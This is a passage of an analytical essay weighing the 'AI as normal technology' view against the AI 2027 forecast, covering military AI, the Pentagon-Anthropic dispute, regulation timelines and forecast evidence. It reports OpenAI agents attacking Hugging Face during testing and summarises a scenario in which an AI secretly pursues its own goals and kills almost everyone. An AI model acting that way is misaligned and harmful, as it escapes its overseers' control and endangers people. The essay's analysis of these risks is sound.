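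Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September for something closer to an agreement. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both men said they wanted to pace the frontier, but they promised only the evaluators, which need not slow development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

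The companies' behavior fits the condition fairly well. They will accept burdens that their competitors share and short delays that protect them from their own mistakes, but they are reluctant to fall behind for the benefit of outsiders. In Narayanan and Kapoor's historical cases, governments solved this problem with regulation. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. His refusal was a political decision that another president could reverse. Still, the companies asking for a common pace could not count on the federal government, the only institution able to impose one on all their American competitors.

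### Competition between countries

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other to deploy AI carelessly, because accidents mainly hurt the country that allows them. They compare AI with nuclear power. The superpowers raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, and fear of accidents held back nuclear power in many countries. They add that American and Chinese rhetoric about an arms race is about building models, and that they had seen no similar rush to adopt AI haphazardly.

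The comparison is less reassuring than it seems. Harm can cross borders, as radioactive fallout from Chernobyl did across much of Europe, and a faulty AI agent can damage a foreign company. Rivalry and insecurity can also speed up the adoption of civilian technology. After the 1973 oil crisis, France decided to depend less on foreign oil, and by 1990 it got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders generally do more to speed up adoption when competition between states is stronger, because they want to make their countries less vulnerable to attack or coercion.

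France built its reactors quickly without a disaster like Chernobyl, so fast deployment under pressure need not be careless. France's example also suggests that the decades AI is expected to take to spread are partly a policy choice, which a frightened government could change.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a different reason not to race. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain lasting power from general-purpose technologies more by spreading them through the whole economy than by inventing them first or dominating the most advanced industry. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook its rivals by using new machine tools in many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chips, and many people expected it to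 become the leading economic power. It did not, which Ding attributes to America's success in spreading computers more widely. In both cases, he largely credits schools and universities that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

If Ding is right, a country that gets a new model a few months after its rival loses very little, because adopting the model will take far longer than that. His theory therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that development races matter less than people think. Countries would still compete, though, because a government that accepts the theory should want its hospitals, factories and ministries to adopt AI as fast as they can. Good training and infrastructure would speed adoption, but so would lower safety standards, at least at first.

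Ding's argument also concerns power that comes from productivity. Nuclear weapons gave the United States a huge military advantage in 1945 without spreading through its economy, because a handful of bombs was enough. The safety of his advice therefore depends on whether military AI will provide an advantage only after spreading through the economy, as electricity did, or with just a few systems, as nuclear weapons did.

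### The armed forces

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need deeper analysis. They acknowledge that their comparison with nuclear power relies on this exclusion.

There is a good case that armed forces adopt general-purpose technologies slowly too. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that most theories of military innovation focus on narrow inventions such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, although steam, electricity and computers may have changed war more. Using electricity as their main case, they conclude that the military effects of these technologies are broad but delayed, and depend on a country's civilian industry. Dafoe expects this delay even though he thinks military competition drives technology in the long run.

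Procurement is a large part of the delay. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major weapons programs were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even an initial capability. Armed forces are also divided internally, like any large organization. Farrell and Shalizi describe how the branches of the American military use such different vocabularies that the Pentagon has a program to standardize terms. They think language models could translate between the branches very well. But some of the differences in vocabulary reflect how the branches actually operate, and a smooth translation could hide these until an operation goes wrong.

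The military can deploy software much faster than ships and aircraft. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, published an AI strategy that aimed to give staff new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. According to the strategy, the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. This is almost the reverse of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that users wait longest where errors are most dangerous. The Pentagon may miss its target, and giving staff access to a model may not change how they work, but the strategy still shows how military competition changes what officials regard as cautious.

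Recent wars provide stronger evidence. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said the army adopted the results after a sample check found them about 90 percent accurate, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. If 10 percent of the 37,000 were marked by mistake, that would be about 3,700 people. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

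If the report is accurate, an army gave AI a central role in life-and-death decisions within months of the start of a war. Officers who spent 20 seconds on a target were close to the rubber stamps that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market pressure to eliminate poorly controlled AI, but that pressure was missing here because the mistakes harmed people outside the army.

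The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude, a commercial language model, during the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The public doesn't know exactly what the model did or whether it affected the result.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the most direct test of whether a developer can restrict the use of its AI when a state objects. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon barred the company's products from military contracts on March 3, 2026, calling them a supply chain risk. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon a few days earlier.

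The courts disagreed about whether this was legal, partly because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August a California court called the Pentagon's action under one law unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's action under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns risks from an "adversary", while the second covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

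The appeals court did not require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Refusals that civilian users might regard as a safety feature became grounds for excluding the supplier.

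This is the kind of selection Dafoe described, except that a customer does the selecting instead of an enemy. So far the selection has been weak, since Anthropic's reported revenue suggests that it can survive without military contracts. The company has also challenged the appeals court's ruling. A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to governments, might have had to give in.

The case also contains some evidence of slow change. The Pentagon gave itself until September 30, almost seven months after the decision, to end all its activities involving Anthropic. If removing a model takes that long, the Pentagon's use of it had probably gone beyond a chatbot for a few employees.

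Leaving out the military does little to weaken the forecast of slow economic change. American defense spending is about 3 percent of the economy, and adopting AI in most military jobs, such as logistics, maintenance and paperwork, requires the same reorganization as in civilian ones. The omission is a much bigger problem for the claim that people will keep control of AI by ordinary means. In war, commanders may hand over consequential decisions to AI early, secrecy keeps outsiders from learning about errors, and no regulator has authority over the competing states. The government that is supposed to make companies bear the cost of unsafe AI is also a customer that wants fewer restrictions.

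The exclusion also cannot be kept to military systems, because the Pentagon buys from the same companies that supply hospitals and law firms. Steptoe expects the Pentagon to press contractors harder to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems and from what they deliver to the government. A contractor that also has civilian customers may find it simpler to use one supplier for everyone. It would then choose the one the Pentagon accepts.

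## Whether institutions can adapt in time

Even a government that wants to restrain AI may act too late. Rules change more slowly than the technology they govern, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. A legislature has to find a majority, an agency has to gather evidence and consult the public, and a court has to wait until somebody sues. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow regulation is a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now.

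Acting early is also difficult because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). For example, by the time a scientist traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, the city already depended on cars.

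*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and finds it real but not hopeless. Regulators did make car manufacturers clean up, but only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. Regulating late only counts as success if the damage done in the meantime is reversible. Regulators did best when they already understood how a harm came about, even if the technology was new. They found it harder when the harm depended on how people behaved, and when one name covered many different technologies, as the article says is the case with AI.

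### Capability or use

Whether institutions are too slow depends on whether they have to keep up with AI's capabilities or with its use. The normal technology view holds that AI's effects come from deployment, so it requires institutions to have suitable rules only by the time people rely on a model for something important, not each time a company trains a better one.

For most economic effects, it is reasonable to think that institutions only have to keep up with AI adoption. A government doesn't have to help accountants retrain in the month that a model learns accounting. But institutions have to keep up with what AI can do where a few early users could cause a disaster, or where a model could do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

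Scientists and governments have managed risks from research before. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. According to the UCLA article, such risks are easier to control because public agencies fund much of the research and the scientists form a small, close community. Leading AI companies pay for their own research, so governments can't restrain it by withholding grants.

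### The timetable of AI laws

The table lists the main rules in the order they apply. It combines the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with a comparison of American state laws in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

| Applies from | Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with enforcement from August 2026 |
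| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary promises of internal controls and outside auditors |
| December 2026 | Amendment to the EU AI Act | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
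| January 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 |
| December 2027 | EU AI Act | High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | EU AI Act | High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The European Union's AI Act has banned a few practices since February 2025. Its other rules mostly apply to model developers first and to important uses last. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend nearly the opposite. They want regulators to concentrate on use, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers. They also point out that most high-risk sectors already have strict rules that apply with or without AI. A European hospital must still follow medical device law while it waits for the AI Act's rules on use, so the delay matters most for uses that older laws cover poorly.

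European leaders signed the AI Act in June 2024, and its first requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet the requirements before anyone had explained how. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European lawmakers thus changed the law in eight months, but building the system to carry it out took longer.

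Six technology companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. It took effect immediately because it required so little of them. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Ten doublings

The 42 months between the signing of the AI Act and its first high-risk duties are a long time in AI research. If the time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

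2^(T/d)

If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 10.5 times in 42 months and grows about 1,450-fold. A developer whose model could do ten-minute tasks at the signing would have one that could do tasks of about six working weeks when the duties began.

This ratio does not measure how far institutions fall behind actual use. In the two years to August 2026, a horizon that doubled every four months would have grown 64-fold. In the American surveys, the share of work hours that AI assists rose only from 4.1 to 5.3 percent, an increase of 29 percent. The average does not show that some people use AI for much more important work than they did in 2024, but it is closer than the horizon to what employment or education policy has to deal with.

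A better model also doesn't make every rule obsolete. If an employer must let a person overrule the software that screens job applicants, the same duty applies to next year's software. Rules tied to technical measurements go out of date faster. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the total includes later fine-tuning. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, then two years later a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computing power. The law would still cover the newest and largest models, but it would miss many cheaper ones as capable as those it first covered. This gap matters because hackers already use cheap models.

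### Fast and slow responses

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes in what became known as the Flash Crash. By June 10, the Securities and Exchange Commission had approved circuit breakers that paused trading in a major company's shares after a sudden move. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these curbs as an example of how governments can regulate new uses of automation as they arise. The commission already had authority over the exchanges and experience with similar pauses for the whole market. It also didn't need to settle what had caused the crash, because a pause works whether a person or an algorithm starts the selling.

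Their other examples are less relevant to restraining AI. The Electronic Signatures Act of 2000 helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures legally valid. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small drones replaced legal uncertainty with clear requirements, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Both governed a technology within a few years of its commercial spread, although Congress had ordered the FAA in 2012 to make room for drones. But they gave businesses permission they wanted, so they are weak evidence of how fast a government can limit a profitable technology.

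The European ban on "nudification" systems is a better test. In January 2026, there was an outcry over users of X who had its chatbot, Grok, turn photographs of women and children into sexualized images. European lawmakers then added a ban to the amendment they were already negotiating and agreed on it on May 7, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. The ban applies from December 2, about 11 months after the outcry. It covers systems made for this purpose and general systems that foreseeably produce such images because the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions.

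Lawmakers could act quickly partly because the victim is recognizable in the image, which made the harm easy to attribute. They also had a law to amend and a bill under way, and few people were willing to defend the product. If the bill had passed a few months earlier, the ban would probably have taken much longer.

Social media had almost none of these advantages. Its harms are much harder to attribute than those of a car crash, and no American agency had clear responsibility for the design of a news feed. Car safety also had more time to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, and that society has since had a century to develop standards.

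Harms from AI companions resemble those from social media, but some governments have responded to them sooner. In 2025, about three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, New York began enforcing a law that requires companion apps to remind users they are talking to a machine and to try to detect suicidal thoughts. A further law, signed in October 2026, will restrict manipulative or flattering responses to minors from June 2027. It will be hard to tell whether either law works, because the harms are so difficult to attribute to the apps.

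### Schools

Schools can change their own rules without waiting for a legislature, but they have fallen behind their students. In surveys the RAND Corporation published in September 2025, 54 percent of American students and 53 percent of English, mathematics and science teachers said they used AI for school. Both shares had grown by more than 15 percentage points within a year or two. Only 45 percent of principals said their school or district had any policy or guidance on AI. More than 80 percent of students said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork.

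These figures count against the idea that slow diffusion will give institutions enough time to adapt. Schools only had to keep up with use, the easier of the two tasks, but students didn't need permission to start using AI. An essay written at home is no longer good evidence that a student can write, whether or not the school has adopted AI.

Schools are catching up. RAND found that the share of districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23 percent in autumn 2023 to 48 percent a year later. The share was 67 percent in low-poverty districts and 39 percent in high-poverty ones, so the delay depends partly on money and staff. Schools can also use old methods, such as having students write essays in class. This keeps future grades reliable, but it doesn't make up for the practice students missed during the years a chatbot did their writing.

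### Relying on governments that work badly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lot from institutions that they consider weak. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe "sclerosis in the federal government" and blame "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism". They also warn in their original essay that agencies can lose public trust by adopting AI badly, as New York City did with a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Agencies that struggle with ordinary policy seem unlikely to prepare thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies for AI-assisted attacks.

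Proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology essentially answer that emergency measures need a capable government too. To maintain a restriction, officials would have to license models, control open-weight releases and get other countries to cooperate. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken international inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is much harder to obtain than the knowledge needed to build AI models.

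The answer is convincing for permanent limits on who can have powerful AI, but less so for narrow measures such as testing the newest models before release. Supervising a handful of companies takes far fewer skilled officials than strengthening every hospital and power grid, so a weak government might manage the first and fail at the second.

American states can regulate some AI development without the federal government. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor favor having several regulators, but state laws can't replace a national program to defend hospitals and power grids.

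New York's law will test whether a small office can keep up with advances in AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and a registration portal opened in November. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Officials could therefore learn of a danger before a company releases the model. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face counts as a critical safety incident, the developer will have three days to report it after recognizing it.

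Fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its confirmed 2025 revenue rate of more than $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $3 million in less than 80 minutes. The law will therefore depend more on scrutiny than on fines. A new research center, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will help the office review companies' safety frameworks. To do this well, New York will have to recruit people those companies would pay far more.

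## The debate with the authors of AI 2027 and the signs that would decide it

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents expect institutions to have years, not decades, to adapt to AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. Early in 2027, China steals one of them. By March OpenBrain has a system that programs better than any person, and by September it has one that outdoes its human researchers and secretly pursues goals of its own. A leaked memo alarms the public, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing to China, and a few years later AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company returns to a system that people can monitor and builds a safer superintelligence,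 which a handful of people control.

Kokotajlo's team considered 2027 the most likely single year for such AI, but their median dates, by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2031. Eli Lifland, a team member, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. If 2027 passes without such AI, that would therefore count against the forecast but not refute it.

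### The reply and the answer to it

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that the two had looked only at cautious ones. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but doctors were already asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for hospital approval. AI 2027 also depends far less on hospitals than on AI companies, the government and the armed forces, all of which could hand important work to AI while the rest of the economy changed slowly. This last point is the best argument in the reply, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the military, and AI companies need little time to adopt their own systems.

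The reply also disputes that AI must learn slowly where errors have serious consequences. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken two decades mostly because AI needs so many examples, and future systems may need fewer. That could shorten training, but a car's maker would still have to drive it hundreds of millions of miles to show that it rarely kills anyone.

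On catastrophic risk, the AI Futures Project's reply cites a March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the rise in Covid cases, with "base-raters", who trusted that very bad scenarios seldom happen. The project sees Narayanan and Kapoor as base-raters. One pandemic is a convenient example, and the project admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. Its main point still holds, because being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist. But Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act, by building resilience.

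In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the reply "mostly talks past us" and declined to answer it point by point. They think a middle ground is hard to find because each side has a coherent account of how technology affects society, and combining pieces of both may produce contradictions. For the same reason, they expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong.

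This is too strong, since the same guide accepts that a reader can agree with them about the economy but not about safety. It is harder to compromise on whether better AI can remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. Even there, someone could think AI will remove them in software but not in medicine.

The two sides disagree about the present as well as the future. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The questions were different, and "clinical decisions" probably covers much more than diagnosis.

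When Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be much like 2025. They won't describe 2035 or 2045, because they think detailed scenarios are meaningful only to people who hold the other view. The team finds this frustrating. It guesses from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they expect 50 to 100 years to pass before AI becomes something they can't foresee. It adds that even on that timeline, today's adults would be leaving the problem to their children.

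Both sides have found conversation more productive than written rebuttals. Kapoor has debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Narayanan has debated Kokotajlo.

### What both sides accept

In July 2025, some of them attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The participants tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and failed. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then brought both teams together to write a joint statement. They published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

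Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI". They define this as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within the next decade.

The statement in Asterisk makes several shared predictions:

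- By 2027 or 2028, AI systems may match or beat experts on all the tests that AI companies were using in 2025.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple chores, such as reliably booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year, people will still do most jobs, and the world will look basically as it did in 2025.

Kokotajlo's team only barely agreed with the last prediction. By then their median dates for strong AGI had moved back to 2030, 2033 and 2035.

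Both sides also say that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that developers should have to disclose their safety measures. They agree that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, though only Kokotajlo's team expects AI research to cause one.

The two sides disagree about how strong AGI could be developed. Kokotajlo's team expects automated AI research to produce it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can create it in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from real use, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

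If both sides expect everyday life to look much the same until 2029, most of what people can observe before then won't settle the argument. The best early evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

### How the forecasts have done

Kokotajlo made earlier predictions in a 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like". Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about social effects generally pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast with one of them. For example, he expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges. The record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's capabilities are a poor guide to its effects on society. But it gives less reason to doubt *AI 2027*, because the decisive events in that scenario are technical and happen within a single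 company.

The team graded its newer scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If reality moves at a fraction m of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario places T months after April 2025 takes

T / m months

The scenario's takeoff runs from full automation of programming in January 2027 (about month 21) to superintelligence in December 2027 (about month 33). Dividing these month counts by 0.65 gives December 2027 (month 32) and July 2029 (month 51). The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so its adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

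The team got the 65 percent figure by giving each category of prediction equal weight. The individual predictions averaged 75 percent, but almost half of them concerned computing power. Accuracy also varied widely between predictions. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. On a popular programming test, the best model scored 74.5 percent by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85. The biggest miss was in how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, the team's own estimate of this speed-up was only 17 percent of the predicted amount. Since everything later in the scenario depends on it, the 65 percent average made the forecast look better than it was.

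The team's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using it.

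### A twofold acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the biggest reason for the change. From August to October 2026, METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its researchers. They found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

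If progress is a times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, AI alone makes it

1 + s × (a − 1)

times as fast. With METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 and a share of 80 percent, this gives 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance by November. The model was therefore badly wrong, or METR's estimate is too high.

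The estimate calls for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said the details could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The benchmark covers tasks that are easy to score, and progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With the same 80 percent share, AI alone would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

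Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is much less capable at real work than these forecasts imply. He cites OpenAI's data on the tasks its staff give to AI. The length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his evidence and METR's mostly concern different companies. Both could be right if AI speeds up well-defined research but still struggles with messier work.

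Even some people who expect fast progress think the new forecast goes too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that almost every group had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most.

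### Jobs and productivity

AI may already be making it harder for young people to find work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use payroll records covering millions of Americans to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones at the same companies, so a company's general troubles affect both groups. In August 2025 they reported that employment in the most exposed group had fallen 13 percent relative to the other group since late 2022. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts employment in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of peers.

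The comparison can't rule out causes specific to exposed occupations, such as the end of the pandemic boom in hiring programmers, although the 2025 result held when the economists left out technology companies. Such a gap would also be hard to see in national figures. If young people in exposed jobs made up 2 percent of all workers, a 19 percent fall in their number would reduce total employment by less than 0.4 percent, even if none of those affected found other work. The American unemployment rate was 4.3 percent in January 2026, low by historical standards.

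Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the chatbots arrived, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. But their records end in 2024, when the tools were weaker, and comparing people who have jobs provides little evidence about graduates whom nobody hired.

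Productivity has grown faster, though not unusually fast. Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that American productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. He sees this as an early gain from AI, but the time workers say it saves them would explain at most about half a percentage point of growth a year. Computers produced similar growth in the late 1990s, about 2.5 percent a year.

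### Which signs can tell the views apart

The table compares each side's expectations with the latest figures. Narayanan and Kapoor give few numbers, so some of their entries are inferences from their general argument.

| Sign | Normal technology view | AI 2027 view | Newest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | Rises gradually | AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, then far faster | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 (METR) |
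| Consequential decisions without human review | Rare until a system has a long record | Early and common in AI companies, government and the military | No representative figures; at one software company, human review of code fell from 89 to 68 percent |
| Revenue | Grows as products improve | $55 billion a year for the leading company in 2026 | About $70 billion at OpenAI, according to unnamed sources |
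| Young workers in exposed jobs | Some decline as tasks change | Turmoil for junior programmers by late 2026 | 19 percent below peers in August 2026 |
| Unemployment | No mass unemployment, as people move to other tasks | The same until strong AGI, then a steep rise | 4.3 percent in January 2026 |
| Productivity growth | Gradual gains, as with earlier technologies | The same until strong AGI, then growth without precedent | About 2.7 percent in 2025 |

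The speed of AI research can already distinguish the two views. One year of doubled progress would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they don't think economic effects follow quickly from better methods. Several years in which each round of automation made the next one faster would be harder to reconcile with it. So far the evidence favors Kokotajlo's team on the speed of research, but not on its consequences outside AI companies.

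How often AI makes decisions without human review could also distinguish the two views, but hardly anyone collects the data. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but that figure doesn't measure whether they let it decide anything. A better measure would be the share of benefit claims, loan applications or military targets acted on without a person examining them first.

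Both views are compatible with the current figures on jobs and productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their expectations for AI's effect on work as more aggressive than those of most economists, so a poor job market for graduates doesn't refute them. These figures would decide the debate only at much higher levels. For example, if productivity across the whole economy grew by more than 5 percent a year for several years, it would match the pace American factories reached after 1919, and AI would have brought about that growth decades faster than electricity did.

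OpenAI's reported revenue of $70 billion is well ahead of the scenario but equals only about 0.2 percent of American GDP. If revenue tripled every year, it would equal about 2 percent after two years and 6 percent after three. Sustained growth at that rate would be hard to reconcile with slow diffusion, because customers would have to find enough valuable uses to justify the cost.

### What would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds

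Although critics can reasonably complain that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to refute, the two have said that recursive self-improvement would count against it. In the joint statement they also accept that their view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

Narayanan has offered an earlier test. He told Asterisk that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. Many agents can now book trips and answer email, but those that Rabanser and colleagues tested were still unreliable, so it is doubtful that any has passed his test. Narayanan didn't specify how reliable the assistant would have to be.

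Narayanan and Kapoor are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They write that reaching these thresholds would put much more strain on their claims about non-technical barriers. This could be a fair test of slow diffusion. If agents became able to do most legal work, little change in law firms over the next five years would be strong evidence for their view, while a change in the profession within a year or two would be strong evidence against it.

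The test based on strong AGI is less satisfactory, because Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people may not know whether a company has built AGI, even afterwards. The two could therefore keep denying that it had arrived. The definition in the joint statement makes this harder, since AI that did virtually everything faster and more cheaply than people would soon affect employment and wages. But by the time these effects were clear in the statistics, governments would have lost years they could have used to prepare.
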